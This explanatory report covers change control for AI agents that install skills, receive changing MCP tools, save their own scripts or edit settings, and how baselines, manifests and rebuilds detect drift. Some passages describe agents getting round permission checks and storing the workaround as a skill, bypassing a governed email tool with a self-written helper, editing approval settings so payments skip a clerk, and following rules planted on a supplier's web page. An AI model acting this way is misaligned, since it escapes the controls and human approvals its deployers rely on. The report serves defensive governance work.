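# Change Control for AI Agents That Acquire or Modify Their Own Tools

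## How deployed agents gain tools, and what change control is

Change control is the practice of assessing and approving changes to a working system before they take effect, and recording them afterwards. Operations teams have long applied it to servers, networks and business software, where it is usually clear who wants a change and who approves it. An AI agent consists of an AI model and the software, tools, permissions and stored files that let it act. This complicates change control because several of those parts can change after a reviewer has approved the agent. Sometimes a supplier makes the change, but often the agent does so in the course of ordinary work. A company that approved an agent to read invoices may find a month later that the agent can also send messages, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

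### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or query a database itself, so it relies on the harness, the software around it that runs its tool calls, holds its settings and enforces its permissions. A tool is any function the agent can call to read, compute, write or send something outside the model.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together. The harness gives the model a set of tool definitions. The model emits a structured call, and the harness executes it and returns the result, which may affect the model's next step. The model therefore chooses tools based on little more than their definitions. If a supplier rewords a tool's description, the agent may start using the tool differently even though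 its code is the same. Because the model only produces requests, restrictions have to be enforced outside it.

Permissions determine which tool calls run immediately, which wait for a person's approval and which the harness blocks. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes an agent's action space, the set of actions its tools let it take in the world, from its autonomy, which is how far it proceeds without a human's direction. Autonomy depends on configuration. For example, the coding agent Claude Code takes default permissions from a settings file and has a mode that skips permission prompts. Two agents with identical tools can therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

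Stored files persist between sessions and include standing instructions, the agent's own notes, and saved scripts. The model reads some of these files as directions and the harness runs others as programs, even though they look like data.

An agent in a company's accounts department might have four tools, which let it read the department's mailbox, read the ledger, run Python code, and draft payments. The Python environment has no network access, so code running there cannot send the ledger to anyone. Money moves only when a clerk releases a drafted payment. A reviewer who approved this agent would have relied on both limits.

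### Installing a skill or plugin

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other agents have since adopted it. According to the software company Red Hat, each folder contains a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a short name and description. The agent first loads only these opening lines from each skill. When a request comes in, the model uses them to choose a skill, and the agent then loads the body of that skill's file. The body may point to further documents in the folder, or to scripts in Python, Bash or JavaScript. The scripts can have their own dependencies, and they run with the agent's permissions, which are often the same as the user's.

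A plugin is an installable package that adds tools, skills or settings to an agent. One installation can add several of these, so it may change more than one part of the agent.

Suppose the accounts agent receives scanned invoices that it reads badly, and installs a skill for them. The skill consists of a page of instructions and a Python script that extracts text from images. The agent could already run Python, so its list of tools hasn't changed, but it can now reliably do what it used to do poorly or not at all. Red Hat warns that an automatic upgrade can put malicious code into a skill that was safe when installed, and attackers have already published malicious packages aimed at agents. Red Hat advises reviewing the code of any new version before use, depending on how much risk the organisation will accept. The skill format also has an experimental field where the author lists the tools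 a skill may use. This would limit the damage from a bad skill, but not every agent supports the field.

### Connecting to a server whose tools can change

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by a server. The server may be a small program on the user's own machine or a service that another company runs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, describes the exchange. The client, the part of the harness that implements the protocol, requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and schema of expected inputs. The harness passes these to the model, which selects a tool. The client then sends the call to the server, which returns a result.

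The specification expressly allows the list to change over time, and the server should notify clients when it does. This notice has two weaknesses for change control. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server may send it only to a client that has opened a notification stream and asked for that type of event. The notice also doesn't identify which tool the server's operator has added, removed or reworded, so the client must fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. Lists now also carry caching hints, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced with the July version to reduce needless fetching. The specification's example sets a lifetime of five minutes, during which a client may reasonably keep using the list it has.

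An operator can also rewrite the code behind a tool while keeping its name, description and schema, so a client that compares the tool lists from before and after the change will find them identical.

Most changes to a tool list have innocent causes. In a thread headed *MCP* on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, one contributor describes servers that offer a login tool first and the user's own tools afterwards, and servers that detect the type of project and add tools to suit it. The July specification limits such changes. The list must not vary between connections, or as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. It may still vary with the credentials sent with a request, so an agent that gains broader credentials can receive a longer list.

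*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much servers change, using 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Any given tool on a list approved at first release has therefore probably been changed or withdrawn since. The figures cover each server's whole release history, so they don't give a monthly rate. The most common changes were rewritten descriptions and newly added tools.

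The same researchers tested whether such changes affect what agents achieve. Because old releases often no longer ran, they had a language model modify 123 servers in the ways that human developers had modified theirs. They then gave twelve models 201 tasks on the original and altered versions. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded. Additions and modifications caused the declines, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. The updates were simulated, and none was malicious.

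The accounts agent reads the ledger through an MCP server that the accounting software's vendor runs. The vendor adds a tool called "send message", perhaps so that customers can chase late payers. When the agent next requests the server's list of tools, it gets the new one, although nobody in the accounts department has installed anything.

### Writing and saving a script

An agent that can run code can also write it. Code that disappears when the session ends leaves the agent unchanged, but if the agent saves the code where it will find it again, it has made itself something very close to a new tool.

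The accounts agent writes a Python script to match ledger entries to invoices and saves it for next month. Each step was a permitted use of a tool it already had. No package came in from outside, and no registry holds a copy that a security team could scan. Stein points out that agents that create their own tools expand the range of actions they can take without human effort. They might also reduce the number of public tools, Stein adds, if they can make a reliable tool for each task as needed. Counts of published tools would then understate what agents can do.

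### Editing the agent's own settings

Settings are usually text in a file, so an agent that can write files can edit them unless something prevents it. Depending on the harness, they may cover which servers the agent connects to, which instructions it loads and which calls need a person's approval. Stein notes that Claude Code's settings permit or block specific narrow tools, while potentially risky general-purpose tools, such as those that fetch data from websites, require the user's review.

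The accounts agent has not changed its approval settings, but its Python tool has write access to the folder that holds them. Changing one line could let a payment go out without waiting for the clerk. That edit would remove the human decision that the original approval was based on, without adding a tool. Whether the agent can make this edit depends on where the harness keeps the file and which account owns it, and a reviewer can check both before deployment.

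### How large the supply of tools has become

Stein's study is the largest count of tools that agents can pick up. It began with 73,338 candidate entries from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Removing duplicates and using a language model to discard entries that were not real servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of tools grew roughly 36-fold in a little over a year, from about 4,888 in January 2025.

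Stein also sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. The number of servers able to execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which is directly relevant to an agent in an accounts department. Agents are also helping to build new servers. The share with detectable AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% to 62%. That figure is based on visible traces, such as commits that credit a coding agent, and Stein regards it as an underestimate.

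The study covers only public repositories, so it excludes private tools. Stein could match just 3,854 of the servers to download figures, which count installations rather than calls. The study also does not track changes to individual servers, but Liu and colleagues do. Together, the two studies describe a fast-growing supply of tools that keep changing after people install them. Neither measures how often a deployed agent acquires a new tool by itself, which is the figure an approver would most want.

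### What change control involves

In its guide to security-focused configuration management, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) assumes that a system is typically in a constant state of change because of upgrades, patches and new business needs. Nearly every change affects the system's configuration. NIST aims to keep these changes from damaging security, not to stop them. It is concerned about unapproved components because they rarely have current patches, do not follow the approved configuration, and fall outside the assessment on which the system's authorisation to operate depends.

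The sequence of steps is much the same across the industry, and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* sets it out as a family of numbered controls. It starts with a baseline, the recorded configuration that was reviewed and approved (control CM-2). The organisation updates the baseline at set intervals and whenever it installs or upgrades a component. Under an optional extension, it also keeps earlier versions to support rollback, which means returning to a previously approved configuration. For the accounts agent, a baseline would list the model and harness versions, the four tools with their definitions, the permissions and the stored files. Without a baseline, nobody can detect configuration drift, which occurs when a running system departs from the approved configuration and the change isn't recorded.

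The next step is the change request. CM-3, the control that covers change control itself, requires the organisation to decide beforehand which types of change must go through the process. This decision matters because any other type of change goes ahead without review. For a change that is covered, someone submits a proposal with a justification. Under CM-4, people with the right technical skills then analyse how the change could affect security and privacy before anyone implements it. A stricter version of CM-4 has them try the change in a separate test environment, looking for flaws, incompatibility or deliberate malice.

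A Configuration Control Board or Change Advisory Board commonly approves or rejects the proposal based on the analysis. Staff then deploy the approved change and keep a record of the decision and the change for a set period. NIST also describes optional automated controls that suit software agents well. One blocks any change until the designated approvals are received, and another halts functions or alerts staff when an unauthorised change occurs.

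Work at most organisations would stall if a board had to review every change, so operations teams sort changes into types. A standard change is routine and low in risk, and the organisation approves it once, in advance, within stated limits. A normal change goes through the whole sequence. An emergency change cannot wait, for example when a team must close a security hole overnight. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-128 SecCM-CHANGE-7*, a third-party paraphrase of the NIST guide, describes an emergency process that skips the board's routine review but still requires documentation, an impact analysis and the board's ratification by a deadline after the change.

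NIST's rules on internal connections follow the same reasoning as standard changes. They let an organisation authorise a class of devices, such as printers with specified capabilities, instead of each device individually. Treating an agent's changes as standard is safe only if the stated limits hold when the agent makes them. Organisations will be tempted to treat nearly all of these changes as standard because agents make many small ones.

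The control closest to an agent that installs things is CM-11, on user-installed software. Its current wording, which FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* reproduces for companies selling cloud services to the US government, requires the organisation to set policies for what users may install, enforce them and monitor compliance. FedRAMP, which authorises those services, specifies that this monitoring be continuous. NIST's accompanying discussion, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-11*, lists updates to existing software and new applications from approved stores as examples of permitted installations, and software of unknown or suspect pedigree as an example of prohibited ones.

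CM-11 fits the invoice skill fairly well, except in how it treats updates. It lists them among the permitted installations, whereas Red Hat warns that they can bring bad code into a skill that was safe. CM-14 would help by blocking any specified component that lacks a recognised digital signature. However, Red Hat knows of no widely used scheme for signing skills, so an organisation would have to use the alternative that FedRAMP accepts, a cryptographic hash, which shows whether a file has changed but not who wrote it.

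The accounts agent's other changes fit change control less well. The reconciliation script has no supplier and is never installed, so nothing prompts a change request. The vendor added the "send message" tool without asking its customers, so an impact analysis can precede its use only if the harness withholds new tools until someone has looked at them. An edit to the approval settings would alter the mechanism that is supposed to hold changes back. These three changes and the invoice skill could all be recorded in the same log. It remains to decide which of the four need a re-review, a fresh assessment of the agent that takes far more of people's time than a log entry or an automatic check of the change.

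## What counts as a change in an agent's capability

Re-reviews take a lot of work, so an organisation has to separate changes that affect what its agent can do from changes that only rearrange its files. A capability change is a lasting change in what an agent can reach (its access) or can reliably do (its competence). An agent can gain one without the other. People also say "capability" when they mean disposition, which is what an agent tends to do when it has several options.

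### Access, competence and disposition

An agent's access is the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. The vendor's "send message" tool gives the accounts agent new access, because the agent can now contact people outside the department. It has this access even if it never uses the tool. A reviewer can mostly establish access by reading the tool list, the credentials and the network rules, then testing that the limits hold.

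Competence is how reliably the agent completes a given kind of task with the access it has. The invoice skill adds competence because it helps the agent read scans better without giving it a new tool. Configuration files don't record how often an agent succeeds, so someone has to run it repeatedly on tasks with known answers and count the successes.

Disposition can change while access and competence stay the same. Suppose the invoice skill's instructions say that invoices from regular suppliers need no check against the ledger. This instruction gives the agent no new access and doesn't make it better at reading scans, but the agent now drafts payments it would previously have queried. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying example. A coding agent gets around a permission check to finish a repair, stores the workaround as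 a skill, and uses it again in later work. To detect a change like this, a tester has to offer the agent both an acceptable and an unacceptable way of doing a job and see which one it takes.

Strictly, a change in disposition does not change the agent's capability. It still matters to a reviewer, because approval depends partly on how the agent is expected to behave. A single installation can also change access, competence and disposition together.

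### Throwaway scripts and saved ones

Agents often write code, and they don't reuse most of it. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 105 long desktop tasks, using a small harness they built that works entirely through the command line. The agent created 776 scripts and similar files across 89 of the tasks, and ran only 192 of them more than once. If every file counted as a capability change, reviewers would have to consider an average of more than seven changes per task.

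A more useful test is whether the agent can find and run the script in a later task. Reuse within a task isn't enough. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a network of linked records. It wrote an average of four programs per question and often built new ones from earlier ones, but this happened within a single task. The accounts agent's reconciliation script passes the test because the agent saved it for next month.

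### Placing a change within the system

Gong and colleagues offer a more exact way to describe where a change happens. They write an AI system's lasting state as S = (B, A, θ). B is the computational substrate, meaning the hardware and basic execution components. A is the set of persistent artifacts, such as memory, skills, tools and workflows. θ is the set of model parameters, the values learned during training.

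In each update, an updater generates candidate changes based on the current state, S, and the system's experience, and an evaluator guides the choice among them. The system then applies the chosen change, Δ, to produce the next state, S′ = F(S, Δ). This description doesn't assume that the change is an improvement. In change control terms, the updater submits the change request and the evaluator approves it. An agent that saves its own script acts as both updater and evaluator.

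Gong and colleagues compare forms of self-improvement along three dimensions:

- Persistence is how long an update goes on having effects, from a single episode to later sessions or versions.
- Mutable scope is what the system can modify. At the narrow end this is only its outputs, and at the wide end it includes the procedures that generate and select its updates.
- Loop closure is how much of the process the system carries out without outside intervention, including setting tasks, obtaining feedback, and proposing, selecting and committing updates.

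The accounts agent's four changes differ on all of these except persistence. The edit to the approval settings is still hypothetical.

| Change | Main effect | Persistence | What changes | Loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice skill | Competence | Until someone removes it | Skills | Partial: an outsider wrote it, the agent installed it |
| "Send message" tool | Access | As long as the vendor offers it | Tools | None: the vendor made the change |
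| Reconciliation script | Competence | Next month and after | Tools | High: the agent wrote, judged and saved it |
| Edit to approval settings | Access | Until someone restores the file | The control on payments | High: the agent would make the edit alone |

All four are what Gong and colleagues call persistent system adaptation, whereas local improvement ends with the episode. They reserve the term recursive development for changes to the procedures that produce, evaluate or admit later updates. Editing a settings file to release payments would not qualify, but editing the same file to change which plugins need a person's approval would.

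Loop closure indicates who had a chance to stop a change, which for the script was only the agent. It is a poor guide to how much the change matters. The vendor's tool has no loop closure but lets the agent contact outsiders, while the script has a great deal but doesn't let the agent reach anything new.

### The argument that self-written scripts add nothing

There is a simple argument for leaving self-written scripts out of change control altogether:

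1. The agent that the reviewer approved could already run any Python code it chose to write, within the limits of its environment.
2. A script that it saves runs in the same environment, under the same limits.
3. So whatever the script does, the agent could have done on the day of its approval by writing the same code.
4. A capability change requires that the agent can do something it could not do before.
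5. Therefore a self-written script is never a capability change.

The argument has some experimental support. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang (2026) replaced the usual tools of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with a single tool for running code. Their pass rates were statistically tied with those of the fully equipped agents, both on computation tasks and on changes to existing software. If an agent can run code, purpose-built tools may add little to what it can achieve. The argument also sensibly focuses attention on code execution, since an organisation that approves it without restriction has already approved a great deal.

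The third premise is weak because it relies on the word "could". An agent that writes correct matching code two months out of three could have written it in any given month. Once it has saved a tested version, it can do the job every month, and the definition of a capability change includes what an agent can reliably do.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this in isolation. In its experiment, three models had a command line and ten attempts at each of 65 software issues. One variant added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, which the command line could already do. The overall success rate stayed about the same, which fits the argument, but repeated success on the same issue became more common, which doesn't fit. For the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, the estimated chance that nine attempts at the same issue would all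 succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 25.2% to 28.3%. The likely reason is that the models made fewer malformed commands and broken edits. The tools were designed by people rather than by the agents, and some other ways of repackaging the same functions made consistency worse. Still, the experiment shows that reliability can rise while access stays fixed.

Saving a script raises a separate difficulty. The third premise compares the agent with itself at the time it writes the script, but a later session may run that script when the circumstances that made it correct no longer hold. For example, every invoice might be in pounds when the accounts agent writes its script, and the next month a supplier bills in dollars. An agent writing fresh code might look at the data and notice the change, while one running last month's script might not. Saved scripts can also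 be harder to monitor, because the tool call may show only a file name instead of the code. But a reviewer can read a saved script once and pin an approval to it, which isn't possible with code that the agent improvises each month.

The hardest case for the argument is a script that replaces a governed tool. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that has an email tool subject to company controls, but writes a helper function that sends email directly, bypassing the controls. According to the paper, the agent has changed its own capabilities in a way that nobody anticipated at design time.

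A defender of the argument could reply that if the code environment could send email, the agent had that access from the start. Whoever approved the agent misjudged what it could reach, and the helper only exposed the mistake. This seems right about access, and it suggests that the company should have controlled the network connection as well as the tool. The accounts agent's Python environment has no network access, so the same helper would fail there.

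The reply is incomplete, however, because email that used to pass through the controlled tool now bypasses it for as long as the agent prefers its own function. The agent's disposition has changed even if its access hasn't, and a reviewer who relied on the controls would want to know. The example is a thought experiment, as the paper reports no incidents or tests. Kaptein and colleagues describe the risk as emerging because most enterprise agents deployed in March 2026 did not have unconstrained code execution.

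So the argument holds for access, provided that something outside the script enforces the limits and those limits don't change. A later tool could still supply whatever an old script lacked. The argument does not hold for competence, and "never" is too strong. Researchers have now tested, in several ways, how often self-written tools make agents more competent.

### Experiments with self-made tools

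Agents have written and reused their own tools since at least 2023. Voyager, an agent that played the game Minecraft, kept a library of working programs and reused them in later tasks. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, from the same year, had one model write a Python function for a type of problem so that a cheaper model could apply it. Both systems made code available for reuse only after it passed a check.

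*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied tool-making to ordinary software work, as a cheaper alternative to systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine that improve themselves in long offline runs. The agent started with only a command line and instructions for writing scripts for its own use. After every step, the harness added a reminder to consider writing one. Some of these scripts were general, such as a search tool that skipped irrelevant folders and showed at most 20 matches. Others suited a single problem, such as an analyser for a file format used in library catalogues.

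On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, four models each solved 3 to 5 percentage points more than in the plain harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 70.6% to 75.4%. It is less clear how much of this came from the tools. On a random sample of 50 problems, the same model solved 62% without tool-making, 64% when it read about tool-making only at the start, and 76% with the reminder after each step. It made about three tools per problem with or without the reminder, so pausing to reflect may have helped in its own right, but reflection was not tested without tools. The sample is also small, with each problem worth two points.

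Tool-making hurt the weakest model tested, GPT-5-Nano. It often got stuck in a loop, and its score on the 50 problems fell from 44% to 14%. Newer models have since replaced all those in the experiment. The harness also discarded every tool at the end of its task, so the experiment shows a gain in competence within a task, not a lasting one.

In most experiments from 2026, agents did well with tools they wrote, but few of the experiments isolate the effect of tool-making. When Lu and colleagues told their agent not to change files directly, the share of tasks it fully completed fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. But that restriction also ruled out editing documents from the command line and keeping notes, so the drop can't be attributed to tool-making alone. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* compares an agent that writes its own programs with one that uses ready-made search tools. The agent that wrote programs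 ranked the right answer first more often, by 9.0 percentage points on 100 questions that took many tool calls and by only 1.3 points on the other 610. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) reports a similar benefit in robotics. Four models succeeded more often on five tasks when they used agent-written tools than when they controlled the robot's fingertips directly.

Automatically revising existing tools can also improve an agent's performance. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a system that uses records of past work to edit a customer-service agent's tools. Scores on unseen tasks, averaged over five models, rose in two of three domains.

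### Experiments with self-written skills

Skills that agents write for themselves have done much worse than skills curated by people. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. To test self-written skills, an agent studied a task and wrote a skill for it, with instructions not to solve the task. An agent in a new session then attempted the task with only that skill. All three combinations of model and harness scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower with self-written skills than with no skill. Curated skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

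The researchers read through a small number of runs to find out why. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the generated skill. A file like that is saved, but it adds no competence. In a Claude Code run, writing the skill took up the effort that should have gone into the task. Agents that did use their skills sometimes inherited a confident mistake. One skill insisted that a 3D scan was in millimetres, which put the object's calculated mass out by a factor of a thousand. (The benchmark's checker later accepted the millimetre reading as well, so this example is weaker than it first looks.)

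The size of the loss differs between versions of SkillsBench. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average, but neither version showed a benefit. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment management, also found that self-written skills were usually not enough to improve results. Its agents had to write a skill, reload it and finish the original task within twelve turns. Self-written skills might help if agents could correct them over many tasks, but the benchmark did not test that.

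An agent can also make a good skill worse by trying to improve it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert skills thirty times. In each round, the model saw the latest text and a one-sentence topic, and had to find problems and improve the skill without a task, test result or other feedback. Each model then used the skills it had rewritten. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty, to about 26%. After thirty rewrites, the skills no longer helped on a set of logic questions, and on medical calculations the models did slightly worse than with no skill.

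To find out what had been lost, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills from the topic alone, as a sample of what it would write without the expert's help. They split the expert skills into items, such as steps, commands and rules, and counted how many of the ten samples contained each one. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items found in all ten samples survived, compared with 23.1% of those found in none, so the models had mostly lost what only the expert had supplied. Restoring these expert-only items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost on SkillsBench, while restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. This is good evidence that the missing expertise caused much of the decline.

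Results look better when the agent's skills change in response to test scores. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026) ran a desktop agent through the same tasks 20 to 40 times in each of four applications. After each pass, another model used the agent's recorded actions and scores to create or edit skills. Once the skill library was in use, the agent's average scores were 5.7 to 18.6 points higher than those of a matching agent whose library stayed empty.

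These figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each version only once per application. In the word processor Writer, the learning agent was already 9.1 points ahead before it had any skills, and its later lead was 11.8 points. Some skills were also edited repeatedly without fixing the task that prompted them. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), which tests how agents adapt as their skills and tools change, likewise found that gains from self-improvement were modest and depended on the method.

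### Why the results conflict

Differences in feedback seem to explain much of the disagreement. A script that doesn't work usually fails when the agent runs it, and the agent can fix it immediately. The agents in Live-SWE-agent wrote their tools while working on a problem, after seeing what was slowing them down. The skill writers in SkillsBench had to give advice in advance, and the models in Guo and colleagues' study got no feedback on whether their edits helped.

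The kind of improvement also matters. A script can make a model more reliable at a procedure it already knows, but neither a script nor a skill the model writes from its own knowledge can easily supply a rule the model has never learned. This may explain why self-made tools look best in programming, which models know well. Software engineering was one of the two SkillsBench fields where curated skills helped least.

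The studies also start from different baselines. Xia and colleagues measured improvement over a bare command line, which leaves plenty of room for convenient tools to help. Guo and colleagues began with expert documents, so a rewrite could make them much worse.

Saving code isn't always better than improvising it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. In one condition, the agent had to build and maintain a working simulator of each game. In another, it kept only a written description but could still write throwaway scripts. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2 with the simulator and 58.9 with the description, and it also scored higher with the description at a higher effort setting.

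For the accounts department, the reconciliation script is a fairly favourable case because it is code, the agent can test it, and the ledger shows whether the entries match. The invoice skill would be less favourable if the agent began to revise it without checking the results. The agent might drop a specialist's instructions for unusual invoices and start misreading those invoices again, while its tools and permissions stayed as the reviewer had approved them.

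## Baselines, configuration drift and rollback

An organisation can tell that its agent has rewritten an invoice-processing skill only if it kept a copy of the original. System administrators had the same problem with servers long before anyone deployed AI agents. Their research explains why servers drift from an approved configuration, and why many teams now replace a drifted server instead of repairing it.

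### Divergence, convergence and congruence

*Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) describes three ways of running a group of computers. Under divergence, the machines move away from their baseline. Someone fixes one server by hand, or two automatic tools alter the same machine, and nobody can reproduce the result. The paper suggests asking an IT department how it changes machines in use, adds those changes to the build for new machines, and reaches machines that were off at the time. If the answers differ, the machines are probably diverging. From experience, Traugott and Brown believed that nearly all large organisations had diverging machines.

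Under convergence, a tool repeatedly brings machines back towards the baseline. Mark Burgess developed this approach in the 1990s with the program Cfengine. The administrator describes the desired result, for example that a web server must load one module and must not load another, and the program corrects whatever doesn't match. In *Testable System Administration*, Burgess compares this to satellite navigation, which needs only a destination because it can recalculate the route from wherever the car is. The program is safe to run again because it doesn't change a machine that is already correct.

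Convergence tools check only the files that someone has listed. Traugott and Brown point out that the unlisted files are usually the larger share and may differ between machines. A difference that has no effect today could make next year's update fail, and nobody can rule that out without knowing every future change.

Traugott and Brown recommend congruence, in which every machine matches a complete baseline at all times. A tool records each change since the first installation and can replay them in the same order to produce an identical machine. The order matters because an earlier change can affect the outcome of a later one. They define congruence by the contents of the disk, because people can describe a disk completely but not a machine's behaviour. An agent's behaviour is even harder to describe, so it makes sense to define its baseline by files and settings too, although someone then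 has to check the behaviour separately.

### Why teams came to prefer rebuilding

If a machine doesn't match its baseline when it should, then code, a procedure or security has failed. Staff may find one altered file without knowing what else changed, so Traugott and Brown advise them to correct the cause and rebuild the machine, as they would after a break-in. Rebuilding also makes testing more worthwhile, because the machine in use will be the same as the one that passed the test. Traugott and Brown calculated that most organisations would recover the cost of switching within eight months, but they used their own assumptions and the calculation favoured a tool they maintained.

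Burgess thought rebuilding was crude, like demolishing a building to change a light bulb. Burgess argued that organisations rebuilt systems because they had no easy way to find out what had changed. But Burgess conceded that convergence works fully only when each correction is independent of the others, and software packages tie many changes together. No operating system of the time let administrators manage everything by convergence.

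Virtual machines and containers have since made rebuilding much easier. A team can store an approved image, start a new copy within minutes and delete the old one, often in less time than an investigation would take. The new copy is identical only if the build fixes the version of every component. Traugott and Brown found that a list of package names that had once built a working machine could fail a few weeks later, because the public servers by then offered newer versions. An agent that fetches the latest release of a skill each time it starts has the same problem.

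### What an agent's baseline should record

Software suppliers often list a product's components in a software bill of materials. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, argue that such a list isn't enough for an agent. It might show that the agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. They add the agent's permissions, approval rules, credentials, memory and logging to the list. *AgentFlow* (2026) also calls for the connections between components, such as which agents can call which tools and what those tools can reach. The paper derives its record from an agent's source code, which would not show a tool that a server added later.

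A baseline for the accounts agent might look like this:

| Part | What to record | What can change while the record still matches |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and exact version | The model that the provider runs under that name |
| Harness | Version, and a hash of the settings file | Any settings that the supplier controls remotely |
| Standing instructions | Full text and hash | A web page that the instructions tell the agent to follow |
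| Tools | Name, description, schema and server | The code behind the tool |
| Skills and saved scripts | Hash and dependencies of each file | The services that they rely on |
| Permissions | Approval rules, network rules and credentials | What another system lets those credentials do |
| Memory | A dated snapshot and its hash | Nothing, but the hash stops matching in ordinary use |

For skills, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a similar record in CycloneDX, a format that existing security software can read.

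Memory is the hardest part of an agent to baseline. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an optional hash of an agent's initial memory. But the accounts agent adds notes every working day, so a mismatch a week later would be expected even if nothing were wrong. It helps to store standing instructions, which should rarely change, separately from working notes.

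### How a manifest detects drift

A manifest lists an agent's components with a cryptographic hash for each, a short string that changes if even one character of the component does. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a typical check from an open-source product made by Quadri's company, Veldt Labs. The software hashes a fixed set of fields from the agent's definition, including its instructions, model, tools and access level. It leaves out timestamps and counters and writes the fields in a standard format, so that the same content always gives the same hash. If a later hash differs from the approved one, the software retrieves the approved definition and lists the changed fields for an operator to review.

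*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for standing instructions, which is to compare the hashes every time the agent runs and suspend the agent if they differ. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would therefore suspend the accounts agent. That may be acceptable for a file that changes twice a year, but it would be unworkable for the agent's notes.

A manifest covers only what it lists. Quadri's fields don't include memory or saved scripts, so the accounts agent could save its reconciliation script without changing the hash. Dutta and Moharir's test has a related weakness because it included only declared changes. Their software identified all 33 changes they made to the declared configurations of 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. But if the vendor added "send message" and nobody updated the declaration, the software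 would not detect the change.

The manifest should come from the running system. A program can request each server's current list of tools, read the permissions in force and hash the files on disk. The program should run outside the agent, because an agent that can edit the manifest could hide a change, even by accident.

### What a matching hash can hide

Even a complete manifest cannot detect changes on other people's computers, such as the replacement of a model behind an unchanged name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such replacements by checking 189 endpoints, the addresses to which software sends its requests, every hour for more than four months. Each check asked for a single token, a word or part of a word, and recorded the probabilities behind the model's choice. The paper reports 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, involving seven of the ten providers.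 Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability because the developer has published the model itself. Two providers said they could not share details, though one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

Most endpoints don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works from a model's ordinary output at about a thirtieth of the cost of the alternatives, and reports running it on 131 endpoints. An accounts department could therefore check for a new model itself. The result wouldn't show what had changed or whether the change affects invoices, so the department would still have to rerun its own tests.

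Skills can also stop working without being edited. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests for eight causes, including moved web addresses, retired functions and new login methods. Its test set also contains text edits that make no practical difference. A hash check is misleading in both cases, since it misses the broken skill and flags the harmless edit.

Remote instructions are riskier. If the invoice skill tells the agent to follow the payment rules on a supplier's web page, anyone who can edit that page can change what the agent does without changing the skill's hash. The department can avoid this by copying the rules into the skill.

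### How drift builds up across 200 agents

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of the accounts agent, and each has a 5% chance per week of one unrecorded change. If the changes are independent and nobody reverses them, the chance that a given agent still matches the baseline after 26 weeks is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. About 53 of the 200 agents would match, about 72 would have one unrecorded change, and about 75 would have two or more. More than half would have drifted by week 14.

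The 5% weekly rate is illustrative, not measured. At 1% per week, about 154 agents would still match the baseline after 26 weeks. Some changes would reach all 200 agents at once, such as when the vendor adds a tool to a server they all use, and the company could investigate such a change once. Independent changes take more work because the 147 agents that no longer match the baseline at the 5% rate may also differ from one another, so the company would learn little about the rest by testing one.

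If the company rebuilt every agent from the approved image every four weeks, about 163 agents would still match the image just before each rebuild. Each rebuild would delete any useful scripts the agents had written, unless someone had reviewed the scripts and added them to the image.

### Drift in behaviour

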